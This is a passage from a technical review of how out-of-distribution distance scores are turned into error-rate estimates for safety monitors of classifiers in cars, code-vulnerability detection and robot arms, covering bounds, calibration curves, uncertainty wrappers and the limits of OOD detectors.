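| Scores used | CIFAR-10: grouping | CIFAR-10: trained | ImageNet: grouping | ImageNet: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
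| Mahalanobis distance | 49% | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Existing scores combined | 49% | 71% | 23% | 34% |
| DISC | 51% | 71% | 48% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, combining the existing scores worked as well as DISC for the trained network, so engineers could get the benefit of a profile there without a diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC was far better. Most of its advantage seems to come from comparing different properties of the image. Pixel differences alone, at all noise levels, gave 39%, while all the properties at the single best noise level gave 57%.

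On the ordinary task of separating foreign from familiar images, DISC had an AUROC of 0.740 on ImageNet, compared with 0.653 for the best existing score. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.826, slightly below the 0.842 for Mahalanobis distance. DISC is also slower than most single scores because it needs several passes through the diffusion model for each image.

The trained network can classify only the kinds of shift in its training examples, so it would mislabel a new kind as one of those. Several of the kinds are just different datasets, such as handwritten digits, so the network may partly have learned to recognise how each dataset looks. Distinguishing real fog from real dusk could be much harder.

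Long and colleagues propose a shorter profile of two numbers. They split an image's embedding into a content half and a style half, and measure the distance to the nearest training image in each. A large content distance suggests an unknown object, and a large style distance suggests unusual light or a different camera.

### How far the proof reaches

In the proof by Jaziri and colleagues, Q₁ and Q₂ contain only the kinds of input that P already contains, in different proportions. The proof therefore doesn't show that butterflies and digits must receive the same scores. The evidence for that comes from their experiments, which found overlap in particular detectors.

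The proof also applies when the score is a profile of several numbers. If different images share the same DISC profile, the same construction gives two distributions that DISC cannot distinguish. A longer profile helps because fewer images share all of its values, but the result still applies.

Whether the lost information matters depends on the decision. Suppose the network errs on 2% of the foggy frames at distance 0.3 and on 20% of the dusk frames. The error rate at this distance is then 11% under P, 14% under Q₁ and 8% under Q₂. A car that had learned from P to expect 11% would be wrong under both Q₁ and Q₂, and it could not detect the mistake from distance data alone. If the network erred equally often in fog and at dusk, the car would not need to tell them apart to decide whether to stop.

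A score that equalled each frame's true probability of error would avoid the problem, because frames with the same score would have the same error rate, however common each kind of frame was. That score would be enough to choose between stopping and continuing if the losses from stopping and from errors were fixed. No real score achieves this, so a profile can still help by separating frames that a single distance wrongly groups together.

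The type of shift matters more when the system has several possible responses. It may need to slow down in fog, clean a dirty lens, or involve a human operator when it detects an unknown object, even if the probability of error is the same in all three cases. The distinction is less useful in a car that can only hand control back to its driver.

Paplhám and colleagues give a precise account of when a second number helps. They divide the expected loss at an input into A, the part that even a perfect predictor would suffer because the input is ambiguous, and E, the avoidable part. If an operator limits both the total loss and the avoidable loss on accepted inputs, the best rule is to accept an input when

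(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

for some λ between ½ and 1 that depends on the limits. Each decision still uses one number and one threshold, but different limits need different combinations of A and E, so a system that may face several of them should estimate both. Current methods gain little from doing so. On the two datasets where the total and avoidable losses clearly differed, the best combination of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate.

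## Turning a distance into an expected error rate

With the losses assumed earlier, the car should stop on the motorway when its chance of an error exceeds 0.1%. To compare a distance of 0.48 from the training data with that limit, engineers need a rule that converts distances into error rates. They can get one from labelled data, from an assumption about how operational data differs from training data, or, most often, from both.

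### A bound on operational error

The best-known theoretical link between distance and error is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Let H be the set of classifiers that training could have produced. For every classifier h in H,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

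As before, R_P(h) is the error rate on data like the training data, and R_Q(h) is the error rate on operational data.

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the inputs from P and some share of the inputs from Q. The distance d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of classifiers in H, so it lies between 0 and 2. Engineers can approximate it without labels by training another classifier to tell training inputs from operational ones. If that classifier errs on a share a of the training inputs and a share b of the operational inputs, the distance is about 2(1 − a − b).

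The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H achieves on the two populations:

λ = min over h′ in H of [R_P(h′) + R_Q(h′)]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Wherever h errs on operational data, either h* errs too or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. By the definition of the distance, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on P by at most ½ d(P, Q). They can disagree on P only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

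In practice the bound is often too loose to use. Suppose the camera-steered car's pedestrian detector errs on 1% of daytime frames, and a second classifier can tell day frames from dusk frames, misclassifying 5% of each. The distance is then 1.8, and the bound on the detector's error rate at dusk is 91% plus λ. The true rate could still be 2%, because a large distance does not imply a high error rate.

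Estimating the distance from a finite sample loosens the bound further. With m inputs from each population, Ben-David and colleagues add 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) to the bound, where v measures how flexible the classifiers in H are and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. A linear classifier with 11 features has v = 12, so at δ = 0.05 the extra term is 0.62 for 10,000 inputs and 0.075 for a million. Neural networks usually have a far larger v, which makes the term larger for the same number of inputs.

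The more serious obstacle is λ, because a failure can raise λ without changing the distance. Suppose a classifier chooses only between steering left and steering right, and a wiring fault reverses the steering motor. This is a pure concept shift, which leaves the camera images unchanged, so the distance is zero. But a classifier that made no errors before the fault is always wrong after it. The bound still holds because λ equals 1, since any choice that is right before the fault is wrong after it.

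Engineers need the correct answers for operational data to calculate λ, and with those answers they could measure R_Q(h) directly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) therefore calls λ "nonestimable". For the same reason, Ben-David and colleagues state their result relative to the best joint classifier, and they note that an absolute bound would need stronger assumptions about how the two populations are related.

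It is often reasonable to assume that λ is small. People can recognise pedestrians both by day and at dusk, so a good joint rule exists, although H may not contain it. λ also depends on the embedding. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best joint error was much higher on the features of a network trained to make two domains look alike than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. An embedding can thus reduce the measured distance by discarding information that the classifier needs.

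### An error curve fitted to mixed batches

Another approach is to measure the relation between distance and error on labelled data and assume that it still holds in operation. The Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE) from Farhad and colleagues does this for SafeML's distances. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled calibration data, including data from outside its normal conditions, and sort its predictions into right and wrong.
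2. Build batches with a controlled mixture of the two. If there are 100 batches, batch 30 contains 30% right predictions and 70% wrong ones.
3. Measure each batch's distance s from the training data and fit a quadratic curve that predicts the share of wrong predictions from s.
4. In operation, measure a new batch's distance and read the expected error rate off the curve.

The curve applies only between the smallest and largest distances in the calibration batches, so the estimate u(s) has three parts:

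- u(s) = 0 if s < s_min
- u(s) = a + bs + cs² if s_min ≤ s ≤ s_max
- u(s) = 1 if s > s_max

The published formula has the first inequality reversed. As written, it gives an estimate of zero for every distance in the range where the curve should apply.

SCUE cautiously sets the expected error rate to 1 above the largest calibration distance, but setting it to 0 below the smallest is risky. The team's road-sign network was 99.6% accurate on ordinary validation images. At 30 frames per second, that accuracy would mean an error about every eight seconds, while SCUE could report an expected error rate of zero throughout. A safer lower limit would be the error rate from ordinary testing, plus a margin for sampling error.

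It is hard to tell how well the curves fit. Farhad and colleagues plot the quadratic curves but give no numerical measure of their fit. They do give figures for a distance based on the Epps-Singleton test, which compares Fourier transforms of the two distributions. For that distance they fitted a logarithmic curve and an S-shaped one:

| Curve | Root mean square error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.3313 | 0.8081 |
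| S-shaped | 0.3399 | 0.6221 |

R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcome. For the logarithmic curve, the R² and root mean square error imply a variance of 0.57. But an error rate lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or on a different scale. If the root mean square error is right and the calibration batches are spread evenly from no errors to all errors, the curve is less accurate than always predicting 50%.

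### What the mixed batches prove

Building batches from predictions already known to be right or wrong largely determines the shape of the result. Let F_right and F_wrong be the distribution functions of a feature for right and wrong predictions. A batch in which a share r of the predictions is wrong has the distribution function

F_Q = (1 − r) F_right + r F_wrong

If right predictions have the same distribution as the training data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the batch equals the error rate times the distance of the wrong predictions. The distance then rises linearly with the error rate, regardless of the classifier or the cause of its errors. The calibration therefore shows that wrong predictions differ from the training data, and the smooth curve adds little further evidence.

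Operational conditions rarely change in this way. Suppose wrong predictions have a distance of 0.4, so that the curve gives a 50% error rate at a distance of 0.2. Light fog might shift every frame enough to produce a distance of 0.2 without causing any errors, and the curve would still give an error rate of 50%. Farhad and colleagues reduce this problem by corrupting the calibration images, so that some correct predictions also come from corrupted images. How much this helps depends on whether the corruptions resemble the real change.

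The even spread of error rates in the calibration set also biases the estimate. Suppose a certain distance occurs in 5% of batches with no errors and in 50% of batches in which half the predictions are wrong. If the calibration set has equally many batches of each kind, the average error rate at that distance is 45%. If only one operational batch in a hundred is half wrong and the rest have no errors, the average is 5%. This may partly explain why SCUE rejected more batches than necessary in most of the team's tests.

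Those tests are better evidence than the curve because their batches came from a window sliding over a separate set of images, rather than being assembled to have preset error rates. The calibration images had artificial fog and frost. The table shows the results for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance when SCUE rejected batches with an estimated error rate above 50%.

| Corruptions in the test | Rejected | Wrongly rejected | Missed |
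|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

SCUE was accurate when the corruptions matched those in the calibration set. With snow in place of fog, half its rejections were wrong. The numbers are small and not entirely consistent. The first row implies 12 bad batches, while the same calculation for the other five distances gives 8 or 9. The results also show only whether a batch falls on the right side of a limit, not whether batches with an estimated error rate of 20% really contain 20% errors.

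The continuous estimate did much better than a fixed threshold in the team's comparison. With a limit of 40% and the same corruptions as in calibration, SCUE wrongly rejected 16 batches and missed 15 that it should have rejected. SafeML's Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold, even after retuning, rejected nothing and missed 104.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates SCUE on entirely different datasets. For a road-sign classifier, the estimates for each batch ranged from 0 to 0.11 on road signs and from 0.88 to 1.00 on photographs of house numbers. For a person detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the estimates were 0.01 to 0.15 on COCO and about 0.44 on Cityscapes street scenes. SCUE separated the datasets in both cases, but the article gives no measured error rate for the detector on Cityscapes, so readers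 can't tell whether 0.44 is close to the actual rate.

### Accuracy by distance bin

Engineers can avoid both the mixed batches and the fitted curve by sorting labelled test data into bins by distance and measuring accuracy in each bin. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) did this for software security in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. Their classifiers had to distinguish functions with a security flaw from their repaired versions, so guessing would be right half the time. The test set had 845 such pairs, many from software projects, periods or types of repair missing from the training data.

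The functions were sorted into ten bins of 169 by their distance to the nearest training example, measured in an embedding from CodeBERT, a language model for program code. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest bin to 47.9% in the farthest, and the share of repaired functions that it wrongly called vulnerable rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

Yet the distance was poor at ranking individual errors, with an AUROC of only 0.593. The large drop between the extremes hides how similar the other bins are:

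| Bins | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 83% |
| 2 and 3 | about 66% |
| 4 to 6 | about 62% |
| 7 to 10 | 53% |

The two middle figures follow from the published averages. A tool that handled only the three nearest bins would leave 70% of the functions to human reviewers and still be wrong on 28% of the ones it handled. Sampling error alone could change a single bin's accuracy by six to eight percentage points.

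Distance still gave information that the model's own confidence did not. Ievtushenko and colleagues used the CodeBERT distances to sort the predictions of a larger language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, into bins. The larger model's accuracy fell from 68% in the nearest bin to 54% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to about 78%.

A more specific distance ranked false alarms somewhat better. For each repaired function, the team compared the distance to the nearest vulnerable training examples with the distance to the nearest safe ones. Under this type of measure, the false alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the lowest-risk tenth of functions to 58.8% in the highest-risk tenth. The ratio of the two distances had an AUROC of 0.636.

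The accuracy in a bin depends on the mixture of conditions in it, as with the foggy and dusk frames at the same distance. Here, accuracy was lower on code from unfamiliar projects than on more recent code, although the recent code was farther from the training data. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example of why the bins need labels. A classifier trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees was 100% accurate at 10 to 20 degrees and 22% accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. Both sets lie outside the training range, and labels are needed to tell which one the classifier handles accurately.

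### Distance between a network's outputs

A classifier's output is also a list of numbers, one probability per class, so engineers can measure distances between outputs. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) test this in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* For each class, they average the outputs of all correct training predictions to get a centroid. They set the class's threshold at the smallest distance between that centroid and any wrong prediction, and they expect every prediction closer than that to be right.

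The distance seems to separate correct from wrong predictions almost perfectly. Only 4 of 9,838 correct test predictions on handwritten digits lay at or beyond the threshold, as did 4 of 9,873 on CIFAR-10. On the training data, the overlap was 0.05% for digits and 0.26% for CIFAR-10. Correct test predictions of digits had an average distance between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the digit, while every wrong prediction had a distance of at least 0.69.

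These figures depend on knowing each image's true digit. The results table groups the images by true digit, and wrong predictions have distances of up to 1.40. This is close to √2, the distance between two outputs that each give a different class a probability of 1, so the distances for wrong predictions must be measured to the centroid of the true class. Suppose the network gives an image of an 8 a 99% probability of being a 3 and a 1% probability of being an 8. Its output is about 1.40 from the centroid for 8, but only about 0.01 from the centroid for 3. In operation the true digit is unknown, so the system would measure the distance to the centroid of the predicted digit, get 0.01, and accept the wrong prediction.

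Geometry also explains most of the gap. If a prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the output is at least 0.71 from a centroid that gives that class a probability of 1. The real centroids are slightly less extreme, so the observed minimum is 0.69. Almost any classifier would produce this gap, so it is little evidence that distance can reveal errors. The distance to the predicted class's centroid is mostly another measure of the network's confidence. Sikar and colleagues present the method as a response to distribution shift but tested it only on the standard training and test images.

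In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) combine a classifier's confidence with a separate measure of how familiar an image is. They train a second network to reconstruct the training images and use its reconstruction error to estimate the probability that a new image is familiar. They multiply this by the classifier's probability for its chosen class to estimate the probability that the classification is correct. One adjustable number sets how large a reconstruction error still counts as familiar. They choose it so that, on held-out familiar images, the average estimate equals the classifier's accuracy.

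Even when estimates match average accuracy on familiar images, an estimate of 60% may not mean 60% accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In a test on photographs of a park, the score separated correct predictions from foreign images well (AUROC 0.98), but separated them poorly from errors on familiar images (0.58). Ordinary confidence after temperature scaling, a standard correction, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.56 for foreign images and 0.87 for errors. For speed-limit signs, the combined score did well on both tasks, at 0.94 and 0.97.

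### Estimating accuracy without labels

For a batch, the most direct estimate reweights the results of earlier tests. Suppose the car's calibration data is 90% day, 9% dusk and 1% night, with error rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. The average error rate is 2.1%. An evening batch with 40% day, 50% dusk and 10% night frames has an expected error rate of

0.4 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%

This method is called importance weighting. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, like most methods of this kind, it assumes the correct answer for a given input has not changed. It also needs enough calibration data from the conditions that have become more common. If the 30% figure is based on only 3 errors in 10 night frames, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

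An early alternative predicted accuracy from the distance itself. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, started with labelled images and created thousands of altered datasets by replacing backgrounds and changing properties such as rotation, colour and sharpness. The labels carried over, so they could measure a classifier's accuracy on each dataset. They then measured each dataset's Fréchet distance from the training data in the classifier's embedding:

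FD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

Here μ is a mean and Σ is a covariance matrix. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. This is stronger evidence than SCUE's calibration curve because Deng and Zheng changed the images and then counted the resulting errors.

They fitted a straight line to these results and applied it to real datasets. For comparison, they also estimated accuracy as the share of images on which the classifier's confidence exceeded 0.7.

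| Real dataset | True accuracy | Estimate from distance | Estimate from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 10.1% |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |

Distance gave better estimates than confidence for digits, but worse ones for photographs. An estimate that is off by 14 percentage points, as on USPS and Caltech, is far too inaccurate for deciding whether a car's error rate exceeds 0.1%.

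Most later methods use the classifier's outputs, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes several. The simplest takes average confidence as the estimated accuracy. Another, difference of confidence, estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence. Qwen2.5-Coder's actual accuracy on the most distant code was 54%. Average confidence would have given an estimate of 78%. Difference of confidence would have given 65%, by subtracting the three-point fall in confidence from the model's 68% accuracy on the nearest code.

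Average thresholded confidence uses a confidence threshold set on labelled validation data. If the classifier is right on 97% of validation frames, engineers set the threshold so that 97% of those frames have confidence above it. If only 90% of the frames in an evening batch have confidence above it, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The method corrects for overconfidence that stays the same across conditions, but not for overconfidence that grows as conditions change.

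Other methods compare the mix of a classifier's outputs with the mix of correct labels in the training data. If 20% of the training frames contain a pedestrian and the detector reports one in 5% of the evening frames, the estimated error rate is about 15%. The estimate is wrong if the streets are emptier in the evening. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that such an estimate was usually off by less than 0.1, or ten percentage points, and was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted labels. An estimate with an error that large could reveal a serious failure, but not a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 1%.

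*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods ranked performance well under synthetic corruptions such as added noise and blur, which earlier studies had used most. They generally failed under natural changes such as new camera locations, backgrounds and groups of people. This is discouraging for vehicle makers, because corrupting images is the easiest way to produce calibration data.

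*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports more encouraging results for one measure, the nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities. This norm is high when a classifier is confident and spreads its predictions over many classes. A line relating the norm to accuracy, fitted on synthetic changes, also predicted accuracy on several real datasets, including some where the thresholded-confidence and difference-of-confidence methods gave poor estimates. But Yu and colleagues included the nuclear norm among their ten methods and tested a wider range of changes, so engineers would need to check the norm on labelled data from their own application.

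No amount of unlabelled data can remove the need for an assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that more inputs describe the operational population more precisely but can't reveal which of several possible sets of labels goes with them. Engineers can get guarantees without labels if they assume, for example, pure covariate shift or pure label shift, but they have to justify that assumption for their system using something other than the unlabelled inputs.

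### Uncertainty wrappers and the scope bound

An uncertainty wrapper is a component added around a model to estimate the chance that the model's answer is wrong. It separates the part of the error rate that engineers can measure from the part they must assume. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes three sources of uncertainty. Model fit concerns the model's general error rate within its intended conditions. Input quality concerns factors, such as rain or a dirty lens, that make errors more likely on some inputs. Scope compliance concerns whether the model is operating within its intended conditions.

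For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree. The tree might first separate wet weather from dry and then, in wet weather, separate distant pedestrians from near ones. For each final group, engineers count the model's errors on calibration data and calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. If a group has 3 errors in 1,000 frames, the observed rate is 0.3%, but the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 1.0%.

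People can inspect such a tree and see why an estimate is high, but the estimate can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried several smoother alternatives. Random forests were the most promising, but all the alternatives were harder to interpret and slower to run.

The limits hold only within the intended scope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to include the rest. By the law of total probability,

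p(unsafe) = p(failure in scope) · (1 − p(out of scope)) + p(failure out of scope) · p(out of scope)

where p(failure in scope) is the chance of a failure given that the input is in scope, and likewise for p(failure out of scope). Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume the worst, that the model always fails there. Setting p(failure out of scope) to 1 gives

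p(unsafe) ≤ p(failure in scope) · (1 − p(out of scope)) + p(out of scope)

Suppose testing shows a failure rate of 0.001 in scope, and the system is out of scope 1% of the time. If we assume it always fails out of scope, the overall failure rate is at most 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%. This bound is about eleven times the tested failure rate, and 91% of it comes from the time spent out of scope. The table shows how much different improvements would lower the bound.

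| Change | Failure in scope | Out of scope | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.10% |
| Halve the failures in scope | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 1.05% |
| Remove all failures in scope | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00% |
| Halve the time out of scope | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.60% |

The worst-case assumption is probably too pessimistic for many systems. A detector developed for German stop signs, for example, would recognise most French ones. But even if the model failed on only a tenth of out-of-scope inputs, the scope term would be 0.001, about as large as the term for in-scope failures.

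Kläs and colleagues consider a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. If the car never left its scope, fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images would show with 99.99% confidence that the detector meets this limit. If the car is out of scope 0.05% of the time, the detector's failure rate in scope must be at most 0.15%. The estimate of time out of scope comes from fleet data and expert judgement, and it grows as new signs and vehicles appear. If 0.1% of the test labels might be wrong, the limit for a car that never leaves its scope falls from 149 misses to 64.

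A monitor that detects failures can relax these limits, but only if engineers can measure how often it detects them. They can measure this within the scope. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at the chosen confidence. Engineers can also estimate how well a simple location check works. If half the out-of-scope cases occur outside Germany and satellite positioning catches 99% of those, the scope term falls from 0.05% to about 0.025%.

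Kläs and colleagues would give no such numerical credit to SafeML and similar detectors. Engineers can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on data from within the scope, but they can't measure how often it misses data from outside the scope, because they have no representative sample of that data. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

Farhad and colleagues, by contrast, suggest using SCUE as the scope component of an uncertainty wrapper. But SCUE estimates a batch's error rate, not the probability that the batch is out of scope. If the wrapper used the 0.44 from the Cityscapes demonstration as that probability, the bound would also be about 0.44, whatever the tested failure rate. The wrapper's output would then depend almost entirely on a curve fitted to artificially corrupted images.

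## When distance and failure come apart

The conversions from distance to error rate describe averages. On a single input, the system may fail close to the training data or succeed far from it, so there are four combinations:

| | System succeeds | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near | The car steers correctly on an ordinary daylight frame | A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks calls a dog a cat |
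| Far | A classifier trained on digits tilted by up to 10 degrees reads one tilted by 15 | The same classifier misreads a digit tilted by 100 degrees |

A distance threshold deals correctly with near successes and far failures. It misses near failures, and it raises false alarms on far successes.

An experiment by Römer and colleagues shows how common the awkward cases can be. A simulated robot arm had to push two blocks into matching boxes. In 300 of the 400 test runs, the team changed the size of the blocks and the position of the boxes. The published success rates imply these counts:

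| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged set-up | 89 | 11 |
| Changed set-up | 171 | 129 |

Even a perfect detector of changed set-ups would be a weak guide to which runs will fail. It would catch 129 of the 140 failures (92%), but it would also stop 171 of the 260 successful runs (66%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.59 for a block-stacking task and 0.56 for PushT.

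### Why a foreign input can look familiar

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most OOD detectors don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Detectors based on embedding distance measure whether the input produces unusual features, and those based on confidence measure whether the network's output clearly favors one class.

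Their simplest experiment used a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs, all of which it misclassified because it had no dog class. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, so training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The embeddings of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

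A better distance formula might have worked better on the same embeddings. To estimate how much better, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three foreign collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects from other classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pair of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled embeddings of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector has no foreign examples to learn from, so the oracle has a large advantage. They then tested the oracle on held-out images and treated one minus its AUROC as the error that no feature distance can remove. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar images from foreign ones.

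A distance score can in principle outperform a linear oracle. If the foreign embeddings formed a shell around the familiar ones, Mahalanobis distance would separate them perfectly, while a linear classifier would do no better than chance. But this doesn't seem to happen much in practice. In a comparison of twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, the best of six existing scores consistently did worse than the oracle.

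Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant directions in the embedding. An embedding may have thousands of directions, but only a few distinguish a particular foreign collection, and variation in the rest adds noise to the distance. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the familiar and foreign embeddings together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and chose the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

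The directions that help detection depend on the foreign data. For one transformer, using the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

A one-dimensional example, adapted from one in the paper, shows why. Suppose the brightness of familiar frames has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the brightness of frames with glare has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. Scoring frames by their distance from the familiar mean gives an AUROC of 0.86, and scoring them by brightness, with brighter frames more suspicious, gives 0.92. If the foreign frames are dark instead, with a mean of −2, the distance score still has an AUROC of 0.86, but the brightness score drops to 0.08. Engineers who have only familiar frames can't tell which score to prefer.

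Larger networks trained on more data learn more of the relevant features, but the improvement with scale is slow. With the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

Using the network's confidence does not solve this problem. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network may reasonably be unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, such scores also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

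These results apply directly to failure when images come from new classes, because the network gets every such image wrong. When the lighting or camera changes, a correct answer still exists, and Li and colleagues suggest that users may then prefer a network that handles the change correctly over a detector that reports it. The two aims also conflict, because making a network's output less sensitive to such changes makes that output less useful for detecting them.

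### Judging a monitor by the errors it removes

Guérin and colleagues want monitors judged by the errors they catch, because the inputs that differ from the training data are not always the ones the system gets wrong. Caught errors are easy to count in a test with labelled data.

A short calculation shows how many errors even a perfect OOD detector can miss. Let q be the share of far inputs, and let r_far and r_near be the system's error rates on far and near inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

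q · r_far / (q · r_far + (1 − q) · r_near)

When a detector flags conditions far from training, only a share r_far of its alarms are justified, where r_far is the system's error rate in those conditions. The camera-steered car did a tenth of its driving in the evening, and it erred on 20% of evening frames and 1% of daytime frames. A detector that flagged every evening frame and no daytime frames would catch 69% of the car's errors, but 80% of its alarms would be false.

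Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 scenarios, which combined three image collections, nine kinds of foreign or altered data for each, and two networks. When the foreign images came from new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of errors in the median scenario. It caught a smaller share when the team brightened, blurred or pixelated the images, or made tiny changes designed to mislead the network. On these altered images, it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

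The results depend on how many test images come from new classes. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of which the network misclassifies, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 14%. OOD inputs are probably much rarer in service than in most benchmarks, so the published figures overstate the share of errors that OOD detection would catch.

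The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six, including Outside-the-Box, which checks whether an embedding lies within boxes drawn around the training embeddings. It was clearly the most cautious of the six at catching errors, but this did not show when they scored the monitors on foreign images. Misclassified training images tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes, and one of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000. The team found that leaving these images out when fitting the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68%.

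The main objection is that engineers can't label errors in advance for conditions nobody has seen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that if engineers had examples of a threat, they would normally add them to the training data. Römer and colleagues add that making a robot fail on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all.

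Training a system on examples of one unfamiliar condition may not help it recognise another. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Dang and colleagues tested this problem by setting thresholds for 24 monitors on familiar images alone, familiar images plus the threat under test, familiar images plus the eight other threats, and all of these together. With nine threats, this made 864 cases. They first chose each threshold to maximise F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were justified. In 116 cases, the chosen threshold rejected every image in the test, which made the monitor useless even though the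 calibration data included labelled errors. They attribute this to calibration sets in which errors were either much rarer or much more common than correct answers.

A test can't prove that a monitor will catch errors in conditions nobody foresaw, but that doesn't make OOD detection a better criterion. The monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested learned only from training data, and the team used labelled errors only to score the monitors. Engineers can do the same while keeping some conditions entirely out of development. If they use no foggy images to build or tune the monitor, the share of errors it catches in fog is at least some evidence of how it will perform in conditions they haven't thought of.

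### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

FIPER, a failure detector that Römer and colleagues built for robot arms, needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the policy's next action is also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's embedding, and uncertainty by calculating action-chunk entropy from the movements the policy generates.

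The policies in this study generate movements by random sampling, so the same camera image can lead to different plans. At each decision, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 short plans, depending on the task. For each step in the plans, it sorts the sampled positions into bins and calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in a bin. It then adds up the entropies across steps.

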